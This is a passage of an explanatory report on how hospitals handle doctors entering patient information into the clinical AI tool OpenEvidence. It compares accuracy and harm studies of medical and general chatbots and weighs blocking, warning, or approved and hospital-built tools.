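Feng and colleagues, including Jena, drew their sample from more than seven million questions that physicians asked in one week of June 2026. They excluded any that potentially contained PHI, so they evidently expected some, but they do not report how many they removed. That number would help show whether the Monument physician was unusual. If even one question in a thousand contained PHI, physicians would be sending OpenEvidence about 1,000 such questions a day.

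### General models against medical tools

How much doctors lose when OpenEvidence is blocked depends partly on whether it is better than the tools they can still use. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that suggested it was not. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate's chatbot, Expert AI, against three general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists the same five systems.

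The researchers used three sets of questions:

- 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini got 97.4% right and GPT 94.2%, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate each got about 89%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. On 500 questions, that is about 13 mistakes for Gemini and 55 for each medical tool.
- 500 conversations from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI developed with physicians.
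- 100 questions that NYU's doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers on a four-point scale for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

The general models did better on all three. On the doctors' own questions, OpenEvidence only tied with the AI summaries in Google's search results. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Palmer he doubted that searching medical literature improves answers as much as companies suggest, because the software can retrieve the wrong references.

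OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, both objected. Nadler argued that the general models had probably seen the answers. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, a problem the NYU researchers acknowledged. Prior exposure to the answers could explain much of the gap on MedQA, but not the result on the 100 private questions.

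Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer Health's chief medical officer, objected that language models score the answers in HealthBench and tend to favour those that resemble their own. Feng and colleagues later found some support for this. When they had GPT-5.5 judge the same anonymous answers as their physicians, it strongly favoured its own. The objection again does not apply to the 100 private questions, because physicians scored those.

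OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had not explained how they chose the questions in the private set, and that NYU was developing its own medical model. A stronger objection may be that doctors had originally put these questions to a version of GPT. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it questions of that kind, so these questions may have suited general models from the start.

### OpenEvidence's counter-study

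Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group, Feng and colleagues, to run a new comparison. They posted their results less than two weeks later. The comparison used 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users and included Gemini 3.1 Pro and newer versions of two of the general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each of 149 physicians saw pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialty and chose the better answer on five criteria.

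The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

Many of OpenEvidence's wins were narrow. Physicians rated it more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the other 40.3%. When the researchers counted only answers that a physician called "much better", its overall lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6.

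None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and Feng, a statistician at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% finished the survey. About half of those respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised its style, although OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an account. It kept a smaller lead on 187 questions from HealthBench, which came from outside its platform.

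Each side therefore did better on questions from its own kind of tool. Oermann thought question length might matter, because NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while those in Feng's study were far longer. But most of the 20 questions that Feng and colleagues printed are a single sentence, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Tests of harmful advice

A third group of researchers, the ARISE network, looked for dangerous advice rather than the best answer. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes the group's test, *NOHARM*, which consists of 100 cases from real consultations with specialists and 1,000 altered versions of them. Twenty-nine physicians judged which possible actions in each case would help or harm the patient.

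Palmer reports that in the July 2026 update, OpenEvidence and three competing medical tools (Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The differences among the four medical tools were not statistically significant, and the comparison did not include UpToDate's chatbot.

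| Study | Source of the questions | Who judged the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU, in *Nature Medicine* | Two public tests and 100 questions to NYU's internal GPT | Answer key, automated scoring and 12 physicians | General models ahead |
| Feng and colleagues | 620 questions to OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench | 149 physicians | OpenEvidence ahead |
| *First, do NOHARM* | Real consultations with specialists | Harm ratings by 29 physicians | Medical tools ahead |

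*NOHARM* is probably the best guide of the three for a hospital, because its cases came from neither side's platform and severe errors matter more than polish. Its results make it harder to argue that a hospital could replace OpenEvidence with a general chatbot without worsening the advice doctors get, though they don't prove that OpenEvidence is the best tool available.

### Effects on patient care

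The ARISE researchers also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, which comes closer to measuring the effect of a block. Some used GPT-5.4, some used conventional resources, and some chose their own tool, most often OpenEvidence. Those assigned GPT-5.4 did better on the safety test, but they often ignored its good advice, which limited their improvement. Taking AI away from doctors could therefore make their decisions somewhat worse, at least on written cases. The study did not involve treating patients, and the assigned AI was not OpenEvidence.

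There is less evidence on OpenEvidence itself. Lohr reports that several studies, including one by Mayo Clinic researchers, found its answers generally accurate. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 peer-reviewed studies of the tool up to January 2026, with evidence too varied to form a consistent picture. According to the registry entry for a trial, *OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice*, there is little or no published data on whether the tool properly informs doctors' decisions.

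No study found so far has measured whether OpenEvidence helps or harms patients. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who worked on *NOHARM*, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than a randomised trial can finish. Nadler proposed comparing rates of readmission, medical error, malpractice claims and death across health systems that had happened to adopt different tools.

A block could provide part of such a comparison, since a hospital could look at the same measures before and after it. The results would be hard to interpret, because a hospital that blocks a tool after a privacy incident may also change its training and supervision, some doctors may keep using the app on their own phones, and deaths are too rare at a single hospital for a small effect to show.

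### The doctors' case against a block

Doctors who object to a block can point first to lost time. Doctors sent OpenEvidence about 30 million questions in May 2026, according to the company. With some 700,000 monthly users, that averages about 43 questions each, or two per working day. Assuming, without measurements, that finding each answer elsewhere takes three minutes longer, each user would lose about two hours a month. One doctor might find that merely annoying, but it would add up to considerable work across a hospital with several hundred users.

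More seriously, the doctor might not look elsewhere at all. With a patient waiting, a doctor who would have spent 20 seconds looking up an answer may rely on memory rather than spend four minutes. Memory will often be good enough, but this is least likely outside the doctor's specialty, where many of the questions in the *JAMA* study fell. Emergency doctors and doctors at small hospitals would therefore probably lose the most from a block.

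The hospital can reply that its doctors still have journals, treatment guidelines, colleagues and other reference tools. This is a good reply if the hospital pays for a close substitute. UpToDate's chatbot scored about the same as OpenEvidence on the licensing questions, so a doctor with access to it might lose little more than a familiar interface. The reply is weaker if the substitute only has a separate article for each disease, because a doctor whose patient has three diseases must read three articles and work out how the diseases interact. It is weaker still at night in a small hospital, where there may be no specialist to ask.

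Doctors blocked from OpenEvidence can easily find a general chatbot to use instead, but they can paste a patient's note into it just as easily. The hospital would then lose access to OpenEvidence's medical sources and still have the privacy problem, unless it had an institutional agreement for the new tool.

The tools' errors give the hospital another argument for the block. Doctors working outside their field are the most likely to follow a wrong answer without noticing, a tendency known as automation bias. Some of the decisions that doctors make with less information because of a block would have been wrong with the tool too. But the doctors in the ARISE study did better with AI on balance, so this argument reduces the probable harm of a block without eliminating it.

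A hospital can justify a short block while it finds out what its doctors have entered, since most of them would lose little from a few weeks without the tool. A permanent block with no good substitute is harder to justify, because it takes a useful reference away from every doctor to stop the ones who enter PHI. ICT&health does not report what Monument Health's doctors could use instead, so it is unclear how much they lost.

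## Blocking, warning or providing an approved tool

A hospital whose doctors send patient information to an unreviewed AI tool can block the tool, warn staff about it, or provide a version under its own contract. A block stops the hospital's computers from reaching the tool. With a warning, the hospital tells doctors what they may enter but leaves the decision to them. An approved tool gives the hospital some control over what the vendor does with the information, and usually a record of who used it. Monument Health blocked OpenEvidence. A hospital can also combine these measures, for example by blocking the public website and offering an approved version inside its electronic health record system.

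### How a block works and what it misses

When a doctor enters a web address, the computer looks up the site's numerical address on a directory server. A hospital can set its own directory server to block lookups of OpenEvidence. A firewall can also detect the site's name as the connection opens and end the connection. Hospitals also commonly install filtering software on their laptops and phones, so the same sites stay blocked when a doctor takes a device home.

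The browser encrypts what the doctor types, so a simple filter can detect the site's name but not the text. Some organisations decrypt outgoing traffic from their own machines and scan it for patterns such as record numbers. A hospital that did this could allow OpenEvidence and block only the entries that matched. The scan would probably catch the methotrexate patient's admission note by its record number. If someone had deleted the number, the scan could easily miss the remark about the town's only pharmacy. ICT&health did not report which method Monument used.

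A hospital can do little to block OpenEvidence on a doctor's own phone. Lohr notes that OpenEvidence is a free, downloadable app, and traffic from a phone on a mobile network doesn't pass through the hospital's filter. A hospital can require management software on phones that staff use for work email, but this software normally controls only the work apps.

Switching to a phone may still change what doctors enter. A doctor can't normally paste text from a hospital workstation into a personal phone, so she has to retype the case and will probably leave out most of the note. But OpenEvidence added a free voice mode to its apps in May 2026, so she may not need to type at all. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said clinicians used it while commuting or walking around the hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*. A doctor who describes a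 case aloud could easily say the patient's name out of habit.

A block does not recover any data the vendor already holds. The hospital should get a copy of the doctor's account history before asking the vendor to delete that data, or it may lose the evidence of which patients to notify.

The best argument for a block is speed. An IT department can impose one in a day, while a contract may take months. No source found so far quotes Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, or any other hospital technology leader arguing for a permanent block. Keith Morse, chief medical informatics officer at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, told Arnett, the editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, that it would be "massively risky" to scatter language models through a health system without training and support. That could be a reason for a temporary block, but Morse was arguing for a careful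 introduction, and his hospital has run an internal chatbot for more than a year.

### What a warning depends on

A hospital can also warn staff and leave the tool available. MaineHealth does this with a notice that staff must click through before they reach OpenEvidence. Doctors keep a useful reference, and the hospital makes its rule clear at almost no cost.

A warning relies on every doctor to apply the rule correctly to every question. Most will know that a name is PHI, but fewer will know that an admission date is too. Doctors also see many alerts a day and may click through this one without reading it. Those who open the app directly instead of through the hospital's link won't see it at all.

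Even a warning that works fairly well would let many mistakes through. Suppose 300 doctors each ask 40 questions a month and include PHI by mistake in one question out of 100. That makes 120 improper entries a month, and a warning that halves the error rate would still leave 60. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

I also found no named hospital leader who argues for relying on a warning alone. MaineHealth may have done so only because it could not get the business associate agreement (BAA) it wanted.

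### What an institutional agreement adds

With an institutional agreement, someone authorized to sign for the hospital accepts the BAA, which avoids disputes over whether a resident's click bound the hospital. Doctors can then enter PHI for the purposes the BAA permits. The hospital can also negotiate limits on the vendor's use of the data, such as a ban on selling de-identified questions.

Managed accounts, such as those at UTMB, let a hospital end a doctor's access when the doctor leaves. The Ontario hospital in the Otter.ai case had no such control over its former physician's account.

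An agreement can also give the hospital logs of who used the tool, when, and sometimes what they asked. A privacy officer who hears that a doctor has entered 100 patients' records could then look up the entries instead of relying on the doctor's memory. But a log of questions also contains PHI, so the hospital and the vendor have to agree on who keeps it and for how long.

Isaac Kohane, chair of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, has complained that doctors use tools like OpenEvidence "without visibility or oversight by health care systems", according to Mount Sinai's report on a talk he gave there in December 2025. Managed accounts and logs give a hospital some of that visibility, but only for its own version of the tool. A doctor with a personal account on her phone can still use it under the click-through terms without the hospital seeing that use.

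### How patient data moves from the EHR

Some hospitals build the tool into the EHR so that it can read the chart. The most detailed description of how this could work is a 2025 proposal from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to pilot what would have been OpenEvidence's first link to an EHR. Hospitals that added links later may have built them differently. Travis Zack, one of the people behind the proposal, was then an adviser to OpenEvidence and is now its chief medical officer.

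Under that plan, the question about the woman with pneumonia who takes methotrexate would travel like this:

1. The doctor opens the app, sees a list of the patients on her service and selects one.
2. The app reads certain fields from the patient's record: age, sex, diagnoses, medications, allergies and possibly recent vital signs and laboratory results. It does not read free-text notes.
3. The doctor types "Should I stop this patient's methotrexate?" and submits the question.
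4. OpenEvidence's model uses the question and the fields to search for evidence and returns an answer with citations.
5. The hospital's systems record how often each doctor opens the app, for how long, how many questions they ask and whether they click on the citations. The pilot also logs every answer, and UCSF doctors check a sample for errors.

The doctor starts the process and chooses the patient, and software then selects the facts. Doctors have much less reason to paste a whole note, because a surgeon who doesn't know that warfarin matters no longer has to think to include it. UCSF left out free-text notes to keep the pilot simple, but this also helps privacy, since details such as a daughter's phone number or a remark about the pharmacy would stay in the hospital.

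Even if the software removes the patient's name, the fields may still contain PHI, such as the date of a blood test. A hospital should therefore have a BAA before it turns on such a link.

A colleague commenting on the proposal asked whether OpenEvidence would save the questions and the patient information that came with them. The lead physician agreed that the details of data sharing were very important but did not answer.

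### Mount Sinai, Cedars-Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian

Three large health systems have since announced deployments, and they differ most in how much of the chart they share.

| Health system | Announced | Patient data the EHR sends | Published usage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 31 March 2026 | None, as of June | A third of its 9,000 doctors were regular users before the deal |
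| Cedars-Sinai, Los Angeles | 20 May 2026 | Earlier procedures, other illnesses, medications, allergies and other health data | More than 60% of questions used EHR data six months after launch (company figure) |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | 9 July 2026 | Not specified | None |

Mount Sinai gave physicians, nurses and pharmacists access to OpenEvidence from within Epic, its EHR (Mount Sinai, 2026). The agreement did not give the company Mount Sinai's patient data, according to Lohr. Nicholas Gavin, the chief clinical innovation officer, said the hospital might share data later, after rigorous testing. This kind of link saves doctors from switching windows, but they still have to enter the patient's details themselves. They can paste in a note just as they could on the public website, so the hospital still needs either a BAA that covers the patient details they enter or a firm rule against entering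 them.

Cedars-Sinai (2026) let OpenEvidence use patients' charts and promised that the tool would not store patient information from the electronic health record (EHR) or use it for anything except decisions about that patient's care. The promise does not clearly cover notes that a doctor pastes into the question box. A hospital copying this arrangement would want its contract to cover them.

The trade press has described the Cedars-Sinai link less carefully. Pennic writes both that OpenEvidence never "permanently" stores the data and that it does not store the data at all. A tool that keeps a chart summary for an hour would meet only the first description. Pennic also says the link does not make the hospital more exposed to cyberattacks, which is hard to accept, because any company that receives patient data, even briefly, is another place where an attacker could get it. Pennic is also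 unclear about when the tool reads the chart, saying both that it draws on the patient's data when a clinician submits a question and that it automatically evaluates whatever chart is open.

NewYork-Presbyterian and its two affiliated medical schools are deploying the tool across all their hospitals and care sites in the New York area (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2026). In the announcement, they promise evidence interpreted for "the individual patient", which could mean that the tool will connect to the patient's chart or only that doctors will describe their patients in the question.

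OpenEvidence gave the figure of more than 60% in its December announcement. It shows that doctors use chart data when they can, which means an approved tool can greatly increase the amount of patient information a vendor receives. If a hospital's doctors ask 1,000 questions a day and 600 of those questions draw on the chart, the company receives data on more patients by noon than the Monument physician is reported to have entered in total. With an approved tool, however, the hospital has agreed to the sharing and set conditions for it.

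Hospital leaders have given several reasons for approving OpenEvidence. Gavin told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were asking for it. When he asked one senior physician, who might have been a critic, how soon it should happen, the physician answered, "Yesterday." Shaun Miller, chief health informatics officer at Cedars-Sinai, said a system-wide launch would give everyone equal access and produce early feedback from many specialties. Chif Umejei, chief information officer at NewYork-Presbyterian, stressed the value of searching research in real time. Peter McCaffrey, chief digital and AI officer at UTMB, argued that the hard part is making a tool convenient enough to use while keeping it secure and properly governed. UTMB says more than half of its clinicians now use OpenEvidence.

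All of these people had just adopted the product, and several were speaking in joint announcements with the vendor. McCaffrey's argument is the most relevant to Monument, because doctors who find a secure tool awkward will go back to the app on their phones. Gavin's account also gives a reason for caution, because Mount Sinai, Cedars-Sinai and Sutter Health, a California system that announced its own link on 11 February 2026, all launched the tool across the organisation without the usual small trial. At Cedars-Sinai, at least, a committee of data scientists, clinicians and administrators reviews every AI system before it goes live and audits its effects afterwards.

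### OpenEvidence Enterprise

On 3 December 2026, the company offered a similar arrangement to every health system and medical practice in the United States. The product, OpenEvidence Enterprise, works with any EHR certified to federal technical standards, according to Pennic. It has no licence or integration fee and includes access for the whole institution, an institutional BAA and help with the launch. OpenEvidence says it already partners with more than 500 health systems and provider groups.

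No source found so far reports a response from Monument Health. The offer was two days old on 5 December, so the lack of a reported response is very weak evidence of what Monument will decide.

The offer addresses two objections a hospital is likely to have, since the hospital can now sign a BAA itself and doesn't have to pay for it. The hospital would still have to accept the terms, which MaineHealth was unable to do in its earlier negotiations, and its staff would have to test the link, read the contract and train the doctors.

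Advertising is a harder objection. Mount Sinai, Cedars-Sinai and Sutter were using the version with adverts in May, and partner systems still were in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. Miller defended the adverts by comparing them to those that medical journals have long carried. Nadler said in May that the company was working on a version without adverts for large systems that wanted one and offered enough scope for customised work. A small hospital might not qualify. Pennic's account of the December offer does not mention adverts, but if hospitals pay no fees, the money presumably comes from advertisers or extra services. A hospital should ask whether anything in a patient's chart can affect which advert the doctor sees.

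Each hospital's contract with OpenEvidence determines whether the company may reuse that hospital's data, including de-identified entries. The Cedars-Sinai promise is a good model, but it does not cover other hospitals' data.

The offer does not settle how accurate the tool is, either. The comparisons that put OpenEvidence ahead of or behind general chatbots used written questions and cases, not live charts. More context should usually help, but the UCSF doctors worried that the model might give too much weight to a rare illness in the record that had nothing to do with the question. They wanted to compare doctors using the linked tool, the ordinary app or neither. It would be valuable for one of the new customers to run that study.

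Hospitals may become more dependent on OpenEvidence. Cedars-Sinai plans to put its own care protocols into the platform, and a hospital that does so will find it harder to leave. The company could also start charging for its free product. Its chief technology officer, Zachary Ziegler, has said it is time to aim beyond individual clinicians, according to STAT News' *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals*. A hospital could protect itself by asking for a fixed price for several years and the right to take its protocols and logs elsewhere.

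*Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a competing tool that also reads the patient's chart. Hughes calls the market highly competitive and suggests that free deployment could set OpenEvidence apart.

### Tools that hospitals build themselves

A few large hospitals have avoided some of this dependence by writing their own software. In January 2026, Penn Medicine in Philadelphia introduced Chart Hero, a chatbot that summarises a patient's record and answers questions about it. About 70 clinicians were testing it that month, according to *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026). Srinath Adusumalli, a cardiologist and Penn's chief health information officer, spends the day before a clinic searching through earlier visits, test results and scanned documents to prepare for 30-minute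 appointments. Chart Hero is meant to shorten that work. Each fact in its summaries links to the note or test it came from, so the doctor can check it.

Adusumalli argued that Penn built its own tool because nothing suitable existed when it began, more than a year earlier. The products then on sale produced only fixed summaries, and Penn's staff knew their own data well enough to make something useful quickly.

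Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, would rather build tools than depend on the commercial plans of venture-backed companies. Stanford already runs about 1,500 computer systems, he argues, and each new product brings its own bugs, updates and logins. By mid-January, 1,450 of about 7,000 eligible clinicians were using Stanford's tool, ChatEHR. Shah also co-founded Atropos Health, the company behind the observational studies that OpenEvidence can search.

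A hospital that builds its own tool can measure the tool's errors. In autumn 2025, Stanford checked ChatEHR's summaries against the records and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. An average of about 0.73 per summary were invented, and the rest were mistakes such as a wrong sequence of events. At that rate, a doctor who read 20 summaries before a clinic would see about 15 invented claims. Shah said nobody knows whether that rate is high or low, since few hospitals have measured how often other AI tools, or people, make the same mistakes. Yevgeniy Gitelman, who runs custom software at Penn's innovation centre, does not know when he would feel comfortable telling doctors to stop checking.

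Chart Hero finds information in the patient's record, so it would not replace OpenEvidence, which finds evidence in the medical literature. A doctor could use Chart Hero to look up a patient's latest kidney results but would still need another source to work out how they affect the dose of a drug. A tool like this may still reduce the entry of PHI elsewhere, because doctors can get a long chart summarised without pasting it into a public chatbot.

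Most hospitals lack the resources to build a tool like ChatEHR. Three full-time employees took about four months to produce a prototype and about four more to test it, but they worked in a 900-person IT department and had help from clinicians, researchers and students. Ashley Beecy, the chief AI officer at Sutter Health, told Trang that building such a tool was "resource intensive" and needed continuous maintenance. Two weeks after Trang's article appeared, Sutter Health (2026) announced that it would offer OpenEvidence inside its EHR.

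Boston Children's Hospital gave its staff an internal chatbot as an approved alternative to public ones. The chatbot connects to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so even a hospital-built tool may send text to outside companies and need contracts with them. According to Arnett, the hospital has begun adopting OpenAI's own healthcare product. Sarah Lindenauer, the hospital's senior director of innovation strategy, expects working with a vendor to make more sense in the long run.

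### Do these measures keep PHI out of unapproved tools?

No source found so far measures whether a block, a warning or an approved tool reduces the amount of PHI that doctors enter into unapproved tools. UTMB's figure for clinicians and OpenEvidence's figure for Cedars-Sinai measure only use of the approved tool, and a doctor who uses it could still paste a note into another chatbot.

A hospital that provides an approved tool can't assume that staff will switch to it and stop using unapproved ones, even if the launch is popular. At Stanford Medicine Children's Health, 5% of users accounted for half of all conversations with the internal chatbot, though most of its users are not clinicians and doctors might behave differently.

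A hospital that scans outgoing text could test whether providing an approved tool reduces the number of patient records sent to AI websites. It would count the entries containing record numbers that go to any AI website for three months, introduce the tool in half of its clinics, and compare the two halves over the next three months. A block would be harder to study because the scan doesn't cover personal phones. If the count fell to zero after a block, the hospital would know that doctors had stopped pasting notes on its computers, but not whether some had started dictating them into their phones.

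Without such a test, a hospital has to reason from why doctors paste notes. They do it because the tool needs details and copying is quick. An approved tool that reads the chart removes the need to paste, so it seems the most likely to work. A block makes pasting inconvenient but leaves the doctor with the same question. A warning changes neither the need to paste nor how easy it is, so it probably does the least, although it takes so little to add that a hospital might as well have one.

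### A small rural system and a large academic one

The balance depends on how many specialists, lawyers and programmers a hospital has. Compare a rural system of 60 doctors and a handful of computer staff with an academic one of several thousand doctors:

| Response | Small rural system | Large academic system |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Quick to impose, but doctors have few specialists to ask instead | Affects far more users, but specialists are usually on call |
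| Warning | Cheap; managers can talk to every doctor in person | Cheap, but managers cannot easily tell who has understood it |
| Vendor's approved tool | Affordable if free; little power to change the contract | More bargaining power and staff to audit the tool |
| Hospital-built tool | Unrealistic without outside help | Possible, with a permanent team to maintain it |

Before December 2026, the rural system might have had to choose between a block and a warning because it could not afford an approved tool. A free tool with an institutional BAA gives it a third choice. The vendor's standard terms may be worse than those a large system could negotiate, but they would be better than 60 separate click-through agreements. The system could hire a lawyer for a few days to review the vendor's terms, or share that cost with neighbouring hospitals.

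Michael Roebuck, chief medical information officer at Hurley Medical Center in Flint, Michigan, said OpenEvidence had exceeded his expectations more than any other tool in his nearly 30 years there. Hurley is a teaching hospital that treats many poor patients, so his praise suggests the tool can suit hospitals less wealthy than Cedars-Sinai. However, he gave it in the company's announcement and offered no figures.

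A rural hospital that keeps its block can partly make up for it with other references. Pennic (2026), in *Wolters Kluwer Health Partners with Epic to Deliver Integrated Clinical Content Solutions*, reports that rural hospitals and community health centres can get drug information and patient leaflets inside Epic. A doctor could use these to check a dose or an interaction. They would help much less with an undiagnosed patient who has three failing organs, the kind of case for which Barbara Creighton in Fairbanks uses OpenEvidence.

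A large academic system has less excuse for a permanent block, since it has the staff to review the tool and negotiate a contract. Before signing, though, it may have to account for several legal entities, thousands of existing personal accounts and independent doctors who also work elsewhere. It could reasonably start as Mount Sinai did, with a link that shares no chart data, provided that the BAA covers whatever doctors type. The rural system could start the same way and connect the chart later, once someone has had time to check which fields would be sent to OpenEvidence.
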